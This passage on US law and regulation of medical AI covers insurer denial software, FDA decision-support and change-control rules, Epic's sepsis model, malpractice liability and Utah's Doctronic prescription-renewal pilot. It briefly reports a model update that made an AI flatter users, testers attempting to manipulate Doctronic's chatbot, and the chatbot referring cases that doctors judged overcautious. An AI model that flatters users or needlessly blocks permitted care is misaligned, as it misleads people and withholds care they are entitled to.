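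The guidance came too late for Lokken, and a patient cannot easily sue over a breach of it. CMS enforces the standards, mostly through audits and penalties, and under Tunheim's ruling their existence displaces most state-law claims. The federal rules therefore require insurers to do roughly what the plaintiffs want, but block most of the suits that could force them to do it. The Food and Drug Administration's rules for medical software also offer little help, because they generally exclude programs that insurers use to make coverage decisions.

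California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, goes further. Only a physician or another competent licensed professional, not an insurer's software, may deny, delay or change care on the ground of medical necessity. The software must use the patient's own circumstances and may not rely solely on group data, much as nH Predict does. Insurers must also periodically review the software's performance and outcomes and revise it to keep it accurate. This last duty is unusual in laws on coverage decisions because it addresses change over time as well as who signs the denial.

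Other states followed with different wording. Nebraska forbids insurers to use AI as the sole basis for a denial, and Maryland's law resembles California's. Texas bars automated systems from making a denial "wholly or partly", which is much stricter if courts read it literally. Arizona has required a medical director to review each denial personally since July 2026. None of these laws would have protected Lokken, because the clause that overrode his estate's state claims also overrides state rules on how Medicare Advantage plans make coverage decisions. Federal law also exempts employers that pay their workers' claims directly from these state laws.

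The federal government has tried to override state AI laws more broadly. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. That December President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and calling for a national framework to replace them. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so insurers still have to follow these laws unless Congress or a court overrides them.

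A rule that a clinician must make the decision is only useful if there is good evidence that she made it. Cigna's doctors signed its denials, and UnitedHealth says that a physician made every one of its own. The Court of Justice's SCHUFA test, which is based on how strongly the decision-maker draws on the score, would be a better guide than a signature to whether the clinician made the decision. American regulators could apply something similar by requiring insurers to report how often physicians depart from a forecast and how long they spend on each case. The inspector general has asked CMS to collect data on individual requests, including which contractor handled them, but those data would not show what the physician saw before she signed.

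## Medical software that changes under FDA rules, and the doctor who relies on it

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some software that advises doctors and nurses on patient care, though it generally doesn't regulate insurers' coverage software. If the advisory software counts as a medical device, the FDA reviews it before sale and controls significant changes afterwards. Otherwise, the developer can change it at any time without telling the agency.

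### When advice counts as a device

American law defines medical devices broadly enough to cover software intended for diagnosis or treatment. In December 2016 Congress removed some software from that definition through the 21st Century Cures Act, as FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains. Decision support escapes regulation if it meets four criteria, which Faruq and Deoras (2026), in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, set out for the FDA:

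1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from laboratory tests or sensors.
2. It works with medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or published guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional, not a patient.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that she does not rely primarily on the software.

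The fourth criterion relies on the doctor to check the software's reasoning, because Congress assumed that the FDA would not need to if she could. But the criterion depends on whether the developer intends the software to let doctors check its reasoning, and nobody has to show that they do.

The FDA's guidance, reproduced in full in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), recommends that developers list the software's inputs, describe in plain language how they built and tested it, and point out missing data about the patient. One of its examples is a program that suggests follow-up after a mammogram. The developer says it trained the program on 100,000 cases from ten sites and reports how well the program performed. The FDA still treats the program as a device because the doctor cannot see which facts it took from the patient's record, how varied the training cases were, or what drove the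 recommendation.

Urgency also affects whether software is regulated, because people tend to rely too much on automated suggestions, especially when they have no time to consider anything else. Software that predicts a patient's general risk of heart trouble may avoid regulation, but software that predicts a heart event in the next 24 hours will not. Under the guidance, software that warns staff of sepsis or stroke is a device. The hypothetical triage assistant ranks emergency patients, so it would almost certainly be a device in the United States too.

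The FDA revised this guidance on 6 January 2026 and reissued it with a small correction on 29 January. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that critics of the 2022 version, including the chairman of the Senate health committee, had argued that it imposed conditions not in the statute. The most important change concerns software that gives a single recommendation, such as one named antibiotic. The FDA still considers this a directive, which fails the third criterion, but it no longer intends to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. The developer will usually be the first to judge whether only one option is appropriate, and this can be a moral judgement, for instance when a second treatment is riskier but offers a longer life.

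The FDA made these changes without asking for public comment, which *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) calls unusual for revisions of this size. A later administration could reverse them just as quickly, because the FDA has only promised not to enforce the law.

The exemption does not address changes to the software. A developer that retrains exempt software should update the description it gives doctors, or they can no longer review the real basis of a recommendation. But the developer need not tell the FDA, which would probably learn of a problem only through a complaint. A doctor also learns little about the software's moral behaviour from reviewing one recommendation. She may see that it used the patient's age, but not how many false alarms it allows in order to avoid one missed case.

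### Changes authorised in advance

Regulated software reaches the American market by one of three routes. The riskiest devices need premarket approval, which requires the maker to show that the device is safe and effective. Most others need only 510(k) clearance, which requires the maker to show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The De Novo route is for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk. On any route, the maker normally has to apply again before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. This is more awkward for a model that its maker wants to retrain every three months than for a hip implant.

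In December 2022 Congress added section 515C to the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which lets a maker submit a predetermined change control plan with its application. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker can carry out the changes it describes without applying again. The EU's AI Act has a similar provision for changes specified in advance.

The FDA explained what a plan for AI should contain in its *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (December 2024). In *Small Change*, Baumhardt (2025) found little difference from the 2023 draft, except that the title now covered all AI and not just machine learning. The FDA replaced the 2024 guidance in August 2025 with a version that keeps the same three parts.

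The first part, the description of modifications, lists each planned change. It states whether the software updates itself or a person updates it, how often, and whether all hospitals get the same version or each gets its own. The FDA wants a small number of specific changes that the maker can test. Examples include retraining on new data of the same kind, accepting images from another make of scanner, and adapting the device to a subgroup of the patients it already covers.

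The second part, the modification protocol, sets out how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release it. It must specify the pass marks for the tests in advance. In the third part, the impact assessment, the maker weighs the benefits and risks of each change and explains how the tests control the risks. In slides on the 2025 guidance, the FDA adds that the maker should also assess the changes collectively. This matters because several harmless changes can do damage together, as OpenAI found with the update that made its model flatter users.

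A maker still needs a new application for a significant change that the plan does not mention. It will probably also need one if it makes a planned change without following the protocol, for example by releasing a model that failed a test. Changing the plan itself generally requires one too, and a plan cannot alter the device's intended use. The 2025 guidance includes a flowchart for deciding whether a change needs a new application (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). A device that departs from its plan is generally "adulterated" and "misbranded" in law, and the FDA can seize it or ask a court to stop its sale.

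Section 515C also limits gradual change. When a maker seeks 510(k) clearance by comparing its product with a device that has a plan, it must use the version the FDA reviewed, before any changes under the plan. Otherwise a product could change greatly through a series of small steps. But a modified version becomes a valid basis for comparison once the FDA has cleared it in a later application.

### A sample plan for the triage assistant

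A short plan for the triage assistant might read as follows. A real one would be far longer.

| Part | Sample text |
|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Every three months the provider retrains the ranking model on the past year's visits, using the same inputs. Every hospital gets the same version, and a named employee approves each release. |
| Modification protocol | The provider tests each new version on 1,000 visits to three hospitals whose data it did not use for training. Senior doctors decide the correct category for each patient. The new version must match them at least 90% of the time. Hospitals receive a release note a week ahead. If accuracy in use falls below 88%, the provider restores the old version. |
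| Impact assessment | Benefit: the model keeps up with changes in the patient population. Risk: retraining makes it less accurate. Control: the accuracy test and the return to the old version. |

The month-six update would pass because it kept overall accuracy at 91%, even though the error rate for patients over 80 rose from 9% to 25%. An FDA reviewer would probably object to this plan, since the FDA repeatedly asks makers in its guidance to consider age, sex, race and disease severity. If the provider added a rule that accuracy must reach 85% in every age group, the update would fail, because its accuracy for patients over 80 is only 75%.

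A different update could still pass the stricter test. Suppose the old version made 9 errors among 100 patients over 80, rating 6 patients too urgent and 3 not urgent enough. The new version also makes 9 errors, but rates 1 patient too urgent and 8 not urgent enough. Accuracy is still 91%, both in this group and overall, but the number of patients over 80 left waiting too long has risen from 3 to 8. The update trades more harm to these patients for fewer false alarms, and a plan that measures only accuracy would not detect the change.

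To catch this, the plan needs a separate limit on patients ranked too low in each age group, measured against the version the FDA reviewed. It also needs more patients. Reliably detecting a rise from 3% to 8% takes about 320 patients over 80 for each version, and the sample plan's test has 100. This estimate uses the same formula as the smallest detectable shift in the hospital's error rates. Running both versions on the same patients would reduce the number needed.

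The plan also treats deliberate and accidental shifts differently. A provider that decided to rank patients by expected years of life would probably have to apply to the FDA, because the plan does not describe that change. If the model instead learned that preference from a year of decisions by staff who favoured younger patients, the plan would permit the change as ordinary retraining, although the effect on patients would be the same.

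### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and patients do better if doctors treat it early. In 2018 Epic Systems released a model that gives every inpatient a sepsis score every 15 minutes, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. By 2021, 56% of US hospitals and health systems used software from Epic. Epic's information sheet for the model reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83. AUC is the chance that the model gives a random patient with sepsis a higher score than a random patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

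In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. The AUC was 0.63, about the same as for COMPAS. At the alert threshold they examined, the model flagged 18% of all patients but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 who had sepsis, or 67%. Only 12% of flagged patients had sepsis. The model flagged only 183 sepsis patients whom the hospital's doctors had not given antibiotics in time, 7% of all sepsis cases.

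Much of the gap came from what the model was trained to predict. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* quotes Karandeep Singh, the study's senior researcher, as saying that Epic had used billing codes to decide who had sepsis and had dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. The model therefore learned to predict the sepsis that doctors recognised, at the time they recognised it. This left out the patients who most need a warning, those whose doctors have noticed nothing. It was the same kind of choice as predicting cost instead of illness. Singh objected that Epic's definition was of little use to hospitals or patients, and did not say the company had made an arithmetical mistake.

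Epic disputed the study, Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. A study at one hospital cannot show how a model performs everywhere, and *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83 in other outside tests of the first version. But Epic's figures were at the top of that range. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* found that several of Epic's models did worse in outside studies than in the company's own.

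In 2022 Epic released a second version of its sepsis model. It is a different type of model, predicts a clinical definition of sepsis, and can be trained by each hospital on its own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. Its AUC was higher than the first version's at every site, ranging from 0.82 to 0.92 compared with 0.65 to 0.84 on the same patients.

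Its performance also varied by site. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one health system had to set the alert threshold at 14 out of 100 and another at 37. At those settings, the best site had about three false alarms for each correct one and the worst had nearly seven. A hospital that copied its neighbour's threshold could get a quite different balance of missed cases and false alarms without knowing it.

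The model's measured performance still depends on how sepsis is defined. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran the second version silently at Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group, and compared three official definitions. Across the same 198,494 visits, the definitions identified 5,832, 3,881 and 2,366 cases of sepsis, and the AUC ranged from 0.85 to 0.94. They found no drift over about six months, during which nobody changed the model. When they counted only scores from before staff ordered a lactate test, an early sign that staff suspect sepsis, the AUC under the training definition fell from 0.89 to 0.75.

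The four-site study found no sign that the model served patients worse because of their age, sex, race or ethnicity. But it counted a patient as having sepsis only if staff had taken a culture and given antibiotics, so it could not count anyone whose sepsis they never suspected. If a hospital overlooks sepsis more often in one group, the model may learn to do the same from that hospital's records, and an audit based on those records would not detect this.

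By August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the second version, and more than 100 organisations still used the first. No rule required them to switch. Epic appears to have sold both versions without FDA clearance, although the current guidance describes software of this kind as a device. Clearance was possible, since the FDA authorised Prenosis's sepsis tool in April 2024. If the FDA enforced this interpretation against Epic, the company would need a change control plan that allowed for a different local version at each customer. For now, testing is up to each hospital, and the four-site study recommends that every hospital do its own.

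### Clinician, hospital, manufacturer

If a patient dies because staff ignored a correct alert or acted on a wrong one, the family can sue the clinician, the hospital or the software's maker. Few reported American court decisions concern AI in medical care, so lawyers have to reason from older rules.

A doctor commits malpractice if she fails to give the care that a reasonably competent colleague would have given, and harms the patient as a result. *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (Price, Gerke and Cohen, 2019) considers a doctor's liability when AI advice is right or wrong, and when she follows or rejects it. It concluded that, under current law, the safest course is to follow AI only when it recommends standard care. A doctor who follows correct but unusual advice gains no legal benefit, and one who follows wrong and unusual advice may be liable. The analysis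 also implies that if using a tool becomes standard practice, ignoring it could breach the standard of care.

Updates make it harder to judge whether a doctor reasonably relied on a tool. A doctor who has found a tool reliable for a year acts reasonably in trusting it, even the day after an update nobody told her about. If the hospital passed on a release note and she ignored it, her legal position is much weaker.

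A hospital is liable for its employees' negligence, but many American doctors are independent contractors. In many states it is also liable for its own carelessness in choosing and maintaining equipment. A hospital that kept using Epic's first version in 2025 without testing it could face such a claim, because a leading medical journal had published the evidence against it in 2021. The family would still have to show that a better alert would have changed the treatment, which is difficult when doctors already ignore most alerts.

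The family can sue the manufacturer for negligence or for a defective product, but courts disagree about whether software is a product, as the chatbot lawsuits showed. In most states, a maker of medical products can also meet its duty to warn by warning the doctor instead of the patient. For software that changes, the warning has to reach the doctor with each significant update. Contracts can also shift liability to hospitals and clinicians. Koppel and Kreda (2009) reported in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* that vendors of health records software commonly used "hold harmless" clauses to do this, even for faults that the vendor knew about.

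### When FDA approval blocks a claim

Federal law forbids states to impose safety requirements on a medical device that are "different from, or in addition to" the FDA's. A jury verdict against a manufacturer can count as such a requirement because it in effect requires the manufacturer to make a safer device. Whether it counts depends largely on how the device reached the market.

In Medtronic v. Lohr (1996), the US Supreme Court let a woman sue over a pacemaker that had failed, leaving her in need of emergency surgery. The FDA had cleared the device under its 510(k) process after checking only that it was equivalent to an older one, and had imposed no specific requirements on its design. In Riegel v. Medtronic (2008), a balloon catheter burst in a man's coronary artery during surgery. The FDA had given it premarket approval, which took an average of 1,200 hours of review compared with 20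 for a 510(k). The Court held 8–1 that this approval did impose specific requirements, so federal law blocked claims that the catheter was badly designed or labelled. A patient can still sue if the maker broke the FDA's requirements.

Most AI devices have 510(k) clearance, so their makers usually cannot rely on Riegel. Exempt software has no FDA requirements for state law to conflict with, and in practice neither does a tool like Epic's that the agency has never reviewed. A maker that submits to the strictest review therefore gets the most protection from lawsuits. That makes some sense if the FDA has examined the product that caused the harm.

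A change control plan weakens this assumption. The decision in Riegel rested partly on the fact that a maker may not alter an approved device without permission. With a plan, the FDA has approved a procedure for producing new versions and may never have seen the one that injured the patient. No appeal court seems to have ruled on this. A claim that the maker departed from its plan should survive, because it enforces the FDA's own requirement. A claim that a version was dangerous even though it passed every test in the plan would probably fail for a device with premarket approval. In that case, a plan written in terms of accuracy would let a shift in moral behaviour through and also help protect the maker from claims by the patients it harmed. Makers of 510(k) devices may try the same argument where the FDA has attached specific performance requirements to a plan, but they would have to persuade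 a court that Lohr does not apply.

### What mock jurors make of AI advice

Lawyers settle most malpractice claims according to what they expect a jury to do. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) gives some idea of how jurors might judge a doctor who uses AI. In its experiment, 2,000 American adults, a representative sample, each read one of four versions of a story in which a patient suffered harm after treatment. An AI system recommended either a standard or an unusual drug dose, and the doctor either accepted or rejected the advice. Participants judged it more reasonable to accept advice to give the standard dose than to reject it. Doctors who rejected advice to give an unusual dose, and gave the standard one, got no comparable benefit.

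These results suggest that jurors are more tolerant of doctors who follow AI than the legal analysis by Price and colleagues would predict. Many people may think it is reasonable to follow the advice, regardless of the usual dose.

*Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues, 2025) examined the opposite mistake, a missed diagnosis. In the study, 1,334 American adults read about a patient suing a radiologist for missing either a brain bleed (652 people) or lung cancer (682 people). Each participant read one of five versions of the case and decided whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. The table shows the share who sided with the patient.

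| Version of the story | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist did not use AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it; jurors learn that 1% of its all-clears are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI found it; jurors learn that 50% of its alarms are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

When a radiologist overruled a correct AI system, the share of mock jurors who sided against the radiologist was 17 percentage points higher in the brain bleed case and 13 points higher in the cancer case than when no AI was used. An AI system that agreed with the radiologist did not reliably lower that share. Telling jurors the AI's error rates lowered it substantially in the brain bleed case, but the reduction in the cancer case was smaller and statistically uncertain.

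The participants read a short description alone and online. Real jurors hear expert witnesses and argue with each other, and the patient's lawyer would attack the error rates. All the radiologists in the study had missed a real illness, so the study does not show how jurors treat a doctor who follows a false alarm. Still, both experiments suggest that doctors have a legal reason to go along with the software. A radiologist who thinks an alarm is false knows that overruling it will look bad if she turns out to be wrong. This pressure undermines the federal exemption, which assumes that the doctor will use her own judgement.

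At the University of Michigan, 87% of the patients flagged by the second version of Epic's sepsis model at the study's threshold did not have sepsis. That figure would help a doctor sued for ignoring an alert, but it describes one version at one hospital with one threshold. Her lawyer would need the error rate for the version in use when she ignored the alert, and only a hospital that kept testing the model would have it.

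### The duty not to discriminate through a tool

Malpractice law concerns the care of an individual patient, while a federal rule, section 92.210 of title 45 of the Code of Federal Regulations, concerns differences between groups. The Department of Health and Human Services issued the rule in 2024 under the Affordable Care Act's ban on discrimination. It bars hospitals, clinics, insurers and others that receive federal health funding from discriminating by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability through a "patient care decision support tool", a term that covers paper checklists as well as AI.

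Since 1 May 2025 they must also make reasonable efforts to identify which of their tools use inputs that measure any of these characteristics, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one. The duty to identify these tools is ongoing, so a hospital cannot meet it with a single check at purchase. The hospital bears this duty even though the vendor wrote the software, so it has a reason to demand information from the vendor in its contract.

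In the United States, the hospital with the triage assistant would have had to list it, because age is one of its inputs. Reasonable efforts could well include comparing waiting times by age after each update, which would have exposed the change in month six. The duty would also have covered the algorithm in Obermeyer's study, because its inputs included age and sex, although not race. But a hospital that checked it only for bias by age and sex would have missed the racial bias, which arose because the algorithm predicted cost. A tool that uses none of the listed characteristics is exempt from this duty but still subject to the general ban on discrimination.

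In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down only the parts of the 2024 rules that extended sex discrimination to gender identity. The duty to check decision tools otherwise remained in force going into 2026. However, in April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to cases based on unequal effects without discriminatory intent, which include most cases of biased software. Patients cannot easily enforce the rule themselves, because courts have generally allowed private suits under the civil rights law behind it only for intentional discrimination. A patient can complain to the health department, whose civil rights office can investigate and ultimately cut off a hospital's federal funds, or she can use a hospital's failure to check its tools as evidence of carelessness in an ordinary negligence suit.

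## Utah's pilot of an AI that renews prescriptions

In January 2026 Utah announced a pilot in which a chatbot would decide whether to renew a patient's prescription and send the renewal to a pharmacy. Epic's sepsis model, by contrast, alerts a nurse or doctor, who then decides what to do. Doctronic, the company behind the chatbot, has offered health advice by chatbot since 2023. The chatbot has to weigh the harm to a patient who runs out of medicine against the harm to one who keeps taking a drug that no longer suits her, so it has a moral stance, which an update could shift. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reported that doctors were still approving every renewal seven months after the launch, although early reports had described a system that worked without them.

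### From pill bottle to pharmacy

State officials and Doctronic signed a contract in October 2025 that sets out the pilot's procedure (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026)). The patient proves her identity online and photographs her pill bottle or an old label. The software reads the label and checks it against Surescripts, a national prescription database. The chatbot then asks what the drug is for and whether it is working. It also asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and laboratory tests. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, the chatbot renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. It may not start a new drug or change a dose.

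The chatbot must pass the case to a doctor if Surescripts shows a newer prescription with a different dose, if the patient's information conflicts, or if her condition is complicated. She can ask for a doctor at any point. The pharmacist, who can see that the renewal came from an AI, can also refer the case to a doctor.

The contract limits the chatbot to about 190 common medicines. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) lists the exclusions: controlled substances, injectables, short courses of antibiotics, and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. The last exclusion is not strict, since the permitted list includes the diabetes drug metformin, although the office notes in the memo that kidney tests matter for patients taking it.

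Under the contract, doctors review fewer decisions as the pilot grows.

| Phase | Patients | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before it reaches the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| 3 | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |

*AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* (Becker's Hospital Review) reported that doctors would review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of drug. The signed contract requires 250 patients in total, little more than one per drug on the list, so doctors could finish Phase 1 having seen hardly any patients on blood thinners. The contract lists measures for each phase, such as how often doctors agree with the AI, but sets no pass marks. The state can change the plan in writing, and the company told Fierce Healthcare that only 10% of cases would be reviewed in Phase 2.

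### What the state waived, and what it got in return

Utah runs a regulatory sandbox, which suspends particular rules for a company for a limited time in exchange for safeguards and data. Under the contract, the state's licensing division will not pursue Doctronic for practising without a licence or for breaking certain telehealth rules. It also will not discipline a clinician merely for being the named prescriber on the AI's renewals, as long as the clinician has no direct contact with patients.

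The waiver also frees Doctronic from a telehealth provider's duty to keep medical records and make them available to patients. Doctronic promised to log every decision, so the evidence should exist, but an injured patient may have to invoke federal privacy law or sue to get it. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, asked the state to require records of what information the AI used, what it recommended and how a clinician responded.

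Doctronic's waiver was for 12 months from 24 October 2025, and the company could request one extension of up to 12 more months. Public reports do not make clear whether Utah granted it. Without an extension, Doctronic would have lost its protection from the licensing rules in late October 2026.

In return, the state receives monthly reports, which include complaints and any harm the company learns of, and can end the agreement at any time for any reason. Few regulators have that much control over medical software. But JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process as States Test AI Governance* explains that Utah's definition of regulatory mitigation includes restitution to users and civil fines, and the Doctronic contract provides for neither. If the company breaks its promises, the state can demand fuller reports and a correction plan, and then cancel the waiver. These steps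 protect future patients but do not compensate a patient who has already had a bleed.

### Who pays for a harmful renewal

An injured patient can still sue Doctronic, because the contract preserves every legal remedy she would have had without the state's waivers. Doctronic must also cover any claims against the two state agencies involved. Utah law generally makes the state immune from suits over licensing decisions, so unlike the family in Sanlúcar la Mayor, she would probably not recover compensation from the state.

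However, the policy office found a clause in Doctronic's terms of service asserting that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice", and another limiting damages to $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. In May 2026, four months after the launch, the office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals. *Healthcare AI*, a set of State of Utah slides for the medical board, lists revised terms among the improvements to the pilot. American courts often refuse to enforce such waivers in medical care, but reading one may still deter a patient from contacting a lawyer.

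Doctronic also has malpractice insurance that, according to Becker's Hospital Review, holds the AI to the same standard as a physician. Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* says the company describes the policy as the first of its kind. Neither report names the insurer or gives the coverage limits. Such insurance pays when the insured company is liable, so it would help a patient little if the terms of service defeated her claim.

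The limits matter more for software than for a doctor, because one faulty update can harm many patients at once. If an update caused serious harm in 1 of every 1,000 renewals and the system issued 20,000 before anyone noticed, 20 patients would be hurt. A common policy for an American doctor pays up to $1 million per claim and $3 million a year, so if each patient lost $500,000, it would compensate six of them. Many malpractice policies also cover only claims made while the policy is in force, so a patient who discovered her injury after the pilot ended could find that no insurance covers her claim. However, an insurer that would have to pay for a bad update has a good reason to ask about updates before it sets the premium.

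The patient would still have to prove that the renewal fell below the standard of care. If she had developed a stomach ulcer while taking a blood thinner, she would argue that a competent doctor would have asked about bleeding and stopped the drug. Doctronic could reply that doctors often renew prescriptions with little review, and quote the state's memo. Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, says the courts have not settled who is liable for AI errors, mostly because no one has asked them to decide the question.

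### What 99.2% agreement means

In its application, Doctronic cited a study of 500 urgent-care telehealth visits that compared its AI with the clinicians who saw the patients. Company staff, including both founders, wrote the study. The AI's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases, and its treatment plan "aligned" with the clinician's in 99.2%.

The study tested a different task. A patient with a sore throat needs a diagnosis, whereas a patient renewing a heart drug needs someone to notice what has changed since the last prescription. The measure was also coarse. The diagnoses differed in 95 cases but the plans in only 4, so in at least 91 cases the AI and the clinician disagreed about the illness and still recommended compatible treatment. That can be reasonable, since many minor infections need the same care, but a patient on long-term medication may be harmed by details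 that a broad comparison of plans misses. Agreement also doesn't show that the AI was right, because the AI and the clinician can make the same mistake.

Even a perfect score would provide little evidence about rare errors. If the true rate of serious errors is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when p is roughly 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. Zero serious errors in 500 cases is therefore compatible with a true rate of about 0.6%. Doctronic's founders told Fortune (2026) that tens of thousands of patients might use the system in its first year. At 0.6%, 20,000 renewals would include about 120 serious errors.

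By the same rule, finding no serious errors among the 250 patients in Phase 1 would rule out only error rates above about 1.2%, and finding none among all 1,250 patients in the first two phases would rule out rates above 0.24%. To show that serious errors occur in fewer than 1 in 10,000 renewals, doctors would have to check about 30,000 renewals and find none.

### The first results

TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* and Fierce Healthcare report the first five months' results as percentages, without the number of cases. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a doctor. Doctors accepted 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, for the rest. They considered 31% of the referrals overcautious.

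A second doctor reviewed the renewals the first had not accepted, and in 97% of cases at least one of the two approved. This could only raise the agreement rate, because the renewals the first doctor accepted apparently got no second review. The doctors also worked for Doctronic. They judged each case on what the chatbot had gathered, so they could easily miss a problem it had not asked about. The state has since begun an independent evaluation.

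About three months into the pilot, neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic analyzed the cases in which the AI and doctors disagreed, and told the office that they carried at most "minor-to-moderate risk" on a published scale. Outside testers who tried to manipulate the system found possible vulnerabilities, though the office thought the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely.

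Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals. Doing so would deliberately change the system's moral stance. Of every 1,000 requests, the AI now refers about 280 to doctors, roughly 87 of them needlessly. If, for example, tuning spared 80 patients a needless referral but also let through 10 renewals that a doctor would have stopped, the company would be treating one unsafe renewal as no worse than eight needless referrals. The state has said it is in no hurry to reduce the AI's excessive caution.

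### The doctors' objections

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot. They had learned of it only after it began, and they argued that every renewal requires a clinician to reassess the dose, side effects and interactions. The Utah Department of Commerce refused the next day in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), replying that medical professionals had vetted the pilot beforehand and that a doctor was reviewing every renewal. The doctor's review answers the board's objection only while Phase 1 lasts, because the board objected to an AI renewing prescriptions without a doctor.

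The policy office made a better argument in its May memo. Utah pharmacists can already dispense an emergency refill of up to 30 days or the last quantity supplied without asking the prescriber, and telehealth doctors renew drugs for patients whose records they have never seen. The office also cited an estimate that links about 125,000 American deaths a year to patients not taking their medicine. But it conceded that a pharmacist or emergency doctor can see the patient, and that up-to-date information matters most in long-term illness, for which it had approved the AI.

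In response to the objections, the state removed a drug for irregular heartbeats from the list. The office also proposed that anyone renewing a blood thinner first answer questions about bleeding, with any worrying answer going to a doctor. Under the proposal, Doctronic would have to recommend that patients share their health record or have a free telehealth visit, but patients could decline both.

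In June, the American College of Physicians (2026), which represents 163,000 internal medicine doctors, physicians in related specialties and medical students, called for strong safeguards and continued physician oversight. Public Citizen worried that doctors under time pressure would approve whatever the AI recommended. An official at the Cicero Institute, a think tank that favours medical AI, attributes the opposition mainly to doctors' economic fears. Doctors do have a financial interest, but renewing a prescription can still be unsafe, for example if the patient's kidneys no longer tolerate the drug.

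### The FDA and the spread of the idea

A program that decides for patients, without a clinician to check its reasoning, would not qualify for the federal exemption for decision support. Yet the FDA told Politico in January that the matter was outside its purview. By July the FDA had authorised no AI chatbot and was taking a hands-off approach, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). Doctronic's executives regard the chatbot as practising medicine, which states regulate, and would not say whether they had sought the FDA's permission. The Utah contract makes the company responsible for obtaining any federal permission. One advantage for patients is that, without FDA approval, Doctronic cannot use such approval to block a claim in a state court.

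Lawmakers in Iowa, Idaho and other states have introduced bills to license AI medical services, many based on a Cicero Institute template. In Congress, the Healthy Technology Act, introduced in January 2025, would let an AI system prescribe drugs if the state authorised it and the FDA had approved, cleared or authorised the system. The SANDBOX Act, which Senator Ted Cruz introduced that September, would instead let AI developers obtain waivers from federal regulations for up to ten years, according to the health care law firm Hooper Lundy.

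Utah has since allowed another company, Legion Health, to renew prescriptions for some psychiatric drugs, and in October 2026 it announced three more clinical pilots. One, from Nolla Health, covers AI that prescribes certain acne medicines, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026). Mello calls this kind of growth "scope creep", and warns that once an organisation has accepted an AI system, the vendor may be able to change it significantly with less scrutiny than the system first received.

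### Updates to the model

In its contract with Doctronic, Utah agreed to a system that would change. Doctronic's plan, which is part of the contract, includes "feedback loops that incorporate clinical outcomes into AI training protocols" and regular updates to its safety parameters. But the contract does not require Doctronic to announce an update, test the new version before release or repeat the doctors' reviews. The phases are based on the number of patients, so a model that replaced the original after patient 1,250 would be checked only through the monthly sample.

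Doctronic must report how many requests the AI accepts and refuses each month, so the state would probably notice if renewals jumped from 72% to 85%. But the overall rate could stay at 72% while the AI became more lenient with older patients on blood thinners and stricter with young women renewing birth control. The contract does not specifically require a breakdown by age or drug, although the policy office plans to examine effects on particular groups of patients later.

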